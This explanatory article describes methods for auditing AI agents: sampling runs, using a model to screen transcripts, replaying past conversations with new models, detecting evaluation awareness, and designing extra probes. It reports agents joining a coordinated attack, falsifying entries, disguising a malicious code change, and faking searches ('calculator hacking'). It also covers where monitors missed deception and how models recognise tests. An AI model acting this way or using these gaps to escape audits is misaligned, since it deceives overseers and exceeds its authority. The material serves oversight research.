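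The share also doesn't apply to the whole test, because METR studied only agents that had used the board. For example, if OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents (a made-up number), about 2.3% of them would have joined the attack.

An auditor sampling by date could easily have missed the attack. Twelve whole days drawn at random from July to September would have had a 35% chance of including at least one of the attack's three days. With 700 participants among 30,000 agents, 100 runs drawn at random from the right test would have had a 91% chance of including at least one participant. It therefore makes sense to sample some runs from every large test or project, as well as sampling by date.

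### Software reads every run, people read a sample

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even at a million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years to read.

The investigators instead had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They searched all the transcripts 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or deleting messages. An early search for deception missed all the falsified entries. A later search designed to find them still missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

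The AI readers made other mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had disguised it.

About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the reading. METR saw no sign that the readers had lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. The readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators didn't have time to study the results of several searches. METR thinks a person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but no team could have read everything in the time available.

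An auditor can combine the two kinds of reading by having software screen every run and people check samples of both the flagged and the unflagged runs. Suppose software flags 2% of an agent's runs for breaking a rule. The auditor reads 200 flagged runs and finds that 60, or 30%, are real violations. The auditor also reads 400 unflagged runs, chosen at random, and finds one violation. The estimated prevalence is:

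0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 1/400 = 0.00845, or 0.85%

| | Share of all runs | Runs read | Real violations | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2% | 200 | 60 | 0.60 points |
| Not flagged | 98% | 400 | 1 | 0.25 points |

The unflagged runs account for 29% of the estimate, although the auditor found only one violation among them. An auditor who checked only the flagged runs would have reported 0.6%.

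They also account for about 93% of the variance. The 95% interval for one violation in 400 runs is almost zero to 1.4%, so the overall prevalence could be anywhere from 0.6% to about 2.0%, even if the figure for flagged runs is exact. The software catches nearly every violation if the prevalence is 0.6%, but fewer than a third if it is about 2.0%. The interval would be wider still if the unflagged runs came from only a few windows.

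Reading more flagged runs would barely help. If the auditor can read only 600 runs, reading about 95 flagged and 505 unflagged runs gives the most precise estimate. If the software scores each run, the auditor can also sample more heavily from unflagged runs near the flagging threshold and weight the results to account for this.

The screening is still worthwhile, because reading 600 runs chosen at random from all the agent's work would give a standard error of 0.37 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for the two-stage plan. The human readers should not know which runs the software flagged, because that could influence their judgement.

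### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A company can give a new model the situations recorded in the old model's logs and see what it does, since the logs alone can't directly show how the new model will behave. OpenAI calls this Deployment Simulation, and its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes it as an addition to targeted tests and to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures.

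In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replay past ChatGPT conversations with a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave after release. They pick a user's message at random, delete everything after it and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims to have finished a task. The share of replies with each problem is the forecast. After the release, the researchers make the same measurements on real conversations and compare the results.

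The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI employees, Enterprise customers, the API and the coding agent Codex. The forecasts therefore cover little of the work that companies give to agents.

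The best test was on GPT-5.4, because the researchers fixed their final forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though after the model's release. They compared the forecasts with about 700,000 conversations from a single window, days 7 to 21 after release, so the test could not reveal a problem that occurred only in the first week.

Overall, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each problem would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 problems whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is useful, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much.

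The Decoder reported that the simulation predicted trends correctly 92% of the time, which refers to 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content. A set of prompts chosen for their difficulty predicted the right direction for 7 of the 13. Across all 27 changes in disallowed content, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. The 13 large changes came from only three releases. When OpenAI changes how strictly a model refuses requests, several kinds of content may become more or less common together, so these are not 13 independent tests.

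The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between their replay software and the real service. However, they found that a simulation would have revealed the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

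### Can the model tell that it is a test?

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as people can when they see an auditor. Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts from GPT-5.2 to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each transcript came from real use or an evaluation.

| Transcripts | Classified as an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% |
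| Replayed conversations | 5.12% |
| Traditional evaluations | 98.9% to 100%, depending on the type |

The traditional evaluations were often easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 could tell the difference when asked, but these results don't show that it was thinking about the difference during the test.

The researchers therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought someone was testing its behaviour. They found such signs in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, compared with 26.8% of tests for scheming. They found none in tests of ability, such as mathematics problems, even though the model could recognise nearly all of those as tests when asked. A model might recognise a test without writing about it. Replaying ordinary work seems to remove most of the obvious clues, but it can't prove that the model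 behaves as it would in real use.

### When future use differs from past use

A replay shows how a new model handles old requests. If people start using the model for something else, a forecast based on even a perfect replay may be wrong.

Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, so the choice of weeks to replay matters. They sampled conversations from long periods and later concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. They couldn't be sure, because OpenAI had also changed its system prompts during those periods.

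Williams and colleagues also tried much older requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, but they were still right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better. An outside auditor without access to company logs could use such a collection to compare chatbots roughly, but the researchers did not test whether this would work for agents.

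Agents are harder to replay because they act on other systems. If the old agent deleted a file, the new one can't safely delete it again in the real system. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of a coding agent used by OpenAI's employees, all runs for which they could recover the code as it was at the time. At first, when a model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original run, the old code, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

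A simulation can be convincing but inaccurate. For example, a plausible but wrong error message could lead the new agent to do something it would never do in the real system. Replaying one run at a time would also probably have missed the July incident, because the agents were responding to messages from hundreds of other agents.

Replaying past conversations can also miss rare failures. If a disaster occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including a conversation that would trigger it. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing riskier conversations and correcting the estimate for that choice.

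### Adding trials where the logs are thin

Li and colleagues propose a way to fill audit blind spots, the situations that the old agent seldom or never met, with a limited number of extra trials, called probes. In their method, CAD, the auditor compares two shares for every combination of situation and action. One is d, the share of the new agent's steps that involve that combination. The other is q, its share of the steps in the auditor's data, including both logs and probes. CAD chooses the probes that minimise:

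Σ d²/q

The sum is 1 when the data match the new agent's work exactly. It grows without limit as something the new agent does often becomes vanishingly rare in the data. Li and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the average squared error of the auditor's estimate is at most a constant times this sum, divided by the number of runs.

Suppose an agent handles only emails and payments, and we ignore its choice of action. Half of the new agent's work will be payments, but the auditor has logs of 90 emails and 10 payments. The sum is 0.5²/0.9 + 0.5²/0.1, or 2.78. The auditor can run 40 probes.

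| What the 40 probes contain | Emails in the combined data | Payments in the combined data | Σ d²/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old mix (36 emails, 4 payments) | 126 | 14 | 2.78 |
| The new agent's mix (20 of each) | 110 | 30 | 1.48 |
| Payments only | 90 | 50 | 1.09 |

Probing only payments works best because the logs already contain plenty of emails. With 80 payment probes, the data would contain 90 emails and 90 payments, and the sum would fall to 1. The auditor then weights each observation by d/q so that the combined data represent the new agent's work.

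Real probes are more constrained than this. An auditor can't always place an agent in the middle of a disputed payment, and may have to start with an ordinary request and lead up to the dispute. CAD allows only probes that the agent could reach from its usual starting points. In the experiments, it also split its budget across three rounds, using the results of each to plan the next.

Li and colleagues tested CAD on a driving program in a simulator, with traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The logs recorded human drivers, and the auditor had to estimate how well the program would avoid leaving the road or hitting something. Each trial lasted up to eight seconds. The table gives the typical error over 50 repetitions of each setting, in hundredths of a point on the safety score.

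| Logged trips | Probes | Logs alone | Probes that run the new program as it is | Probes chosen by CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.82 | 3.11 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.82 | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.86 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| 500 | 100 | 4.03 | 1.55 | 1.72 |

With 1,000 logged trips and 50 probes, CAD was clearly better than running the new program unchanged, but with 200 probes it was hardly better. With 500 logged trips and 100 probes, it did slightly worse, though that difference could be due to chance. Every method compared used the old logs, so the results don't show whether an auditor could do just as well by ignoring the logs and averaging the new program's scores over 100 runs.

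CAD also assumes that the auditor knows how likely the new agent is to take each action in each situation. This is reasonable for a driving program with a limited set of controls. But a language-model agent can word the same payment instruction in thousands of ways, and two of its runs rarely reach the same situation. An auditor would have to group similar situations and actions, then estimate the probabilities by running the agent repeatedly. Errors in those estimates would carry over into the result.

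The method estimates an average, so it gives little weight to situations the new agent seldom meets, even if a mistake there would be disastrous. Li and colleagues leave estimating unusually bad outcomes to future work. An auditor worried about unauthorised transfers would need to reserve some probes for them.

Probes for a language-model agent would also have to avoid looking like tests. An auditor could start from a real conversation and change only what is needed to reach the blind spot, such as turning a routine invoice into a disputed one. That should leave fewer clues than a scenario written from scratch. To check, the auditor should mix the altered conversations with real ones and ask a separate copy of the model to tell them apart.
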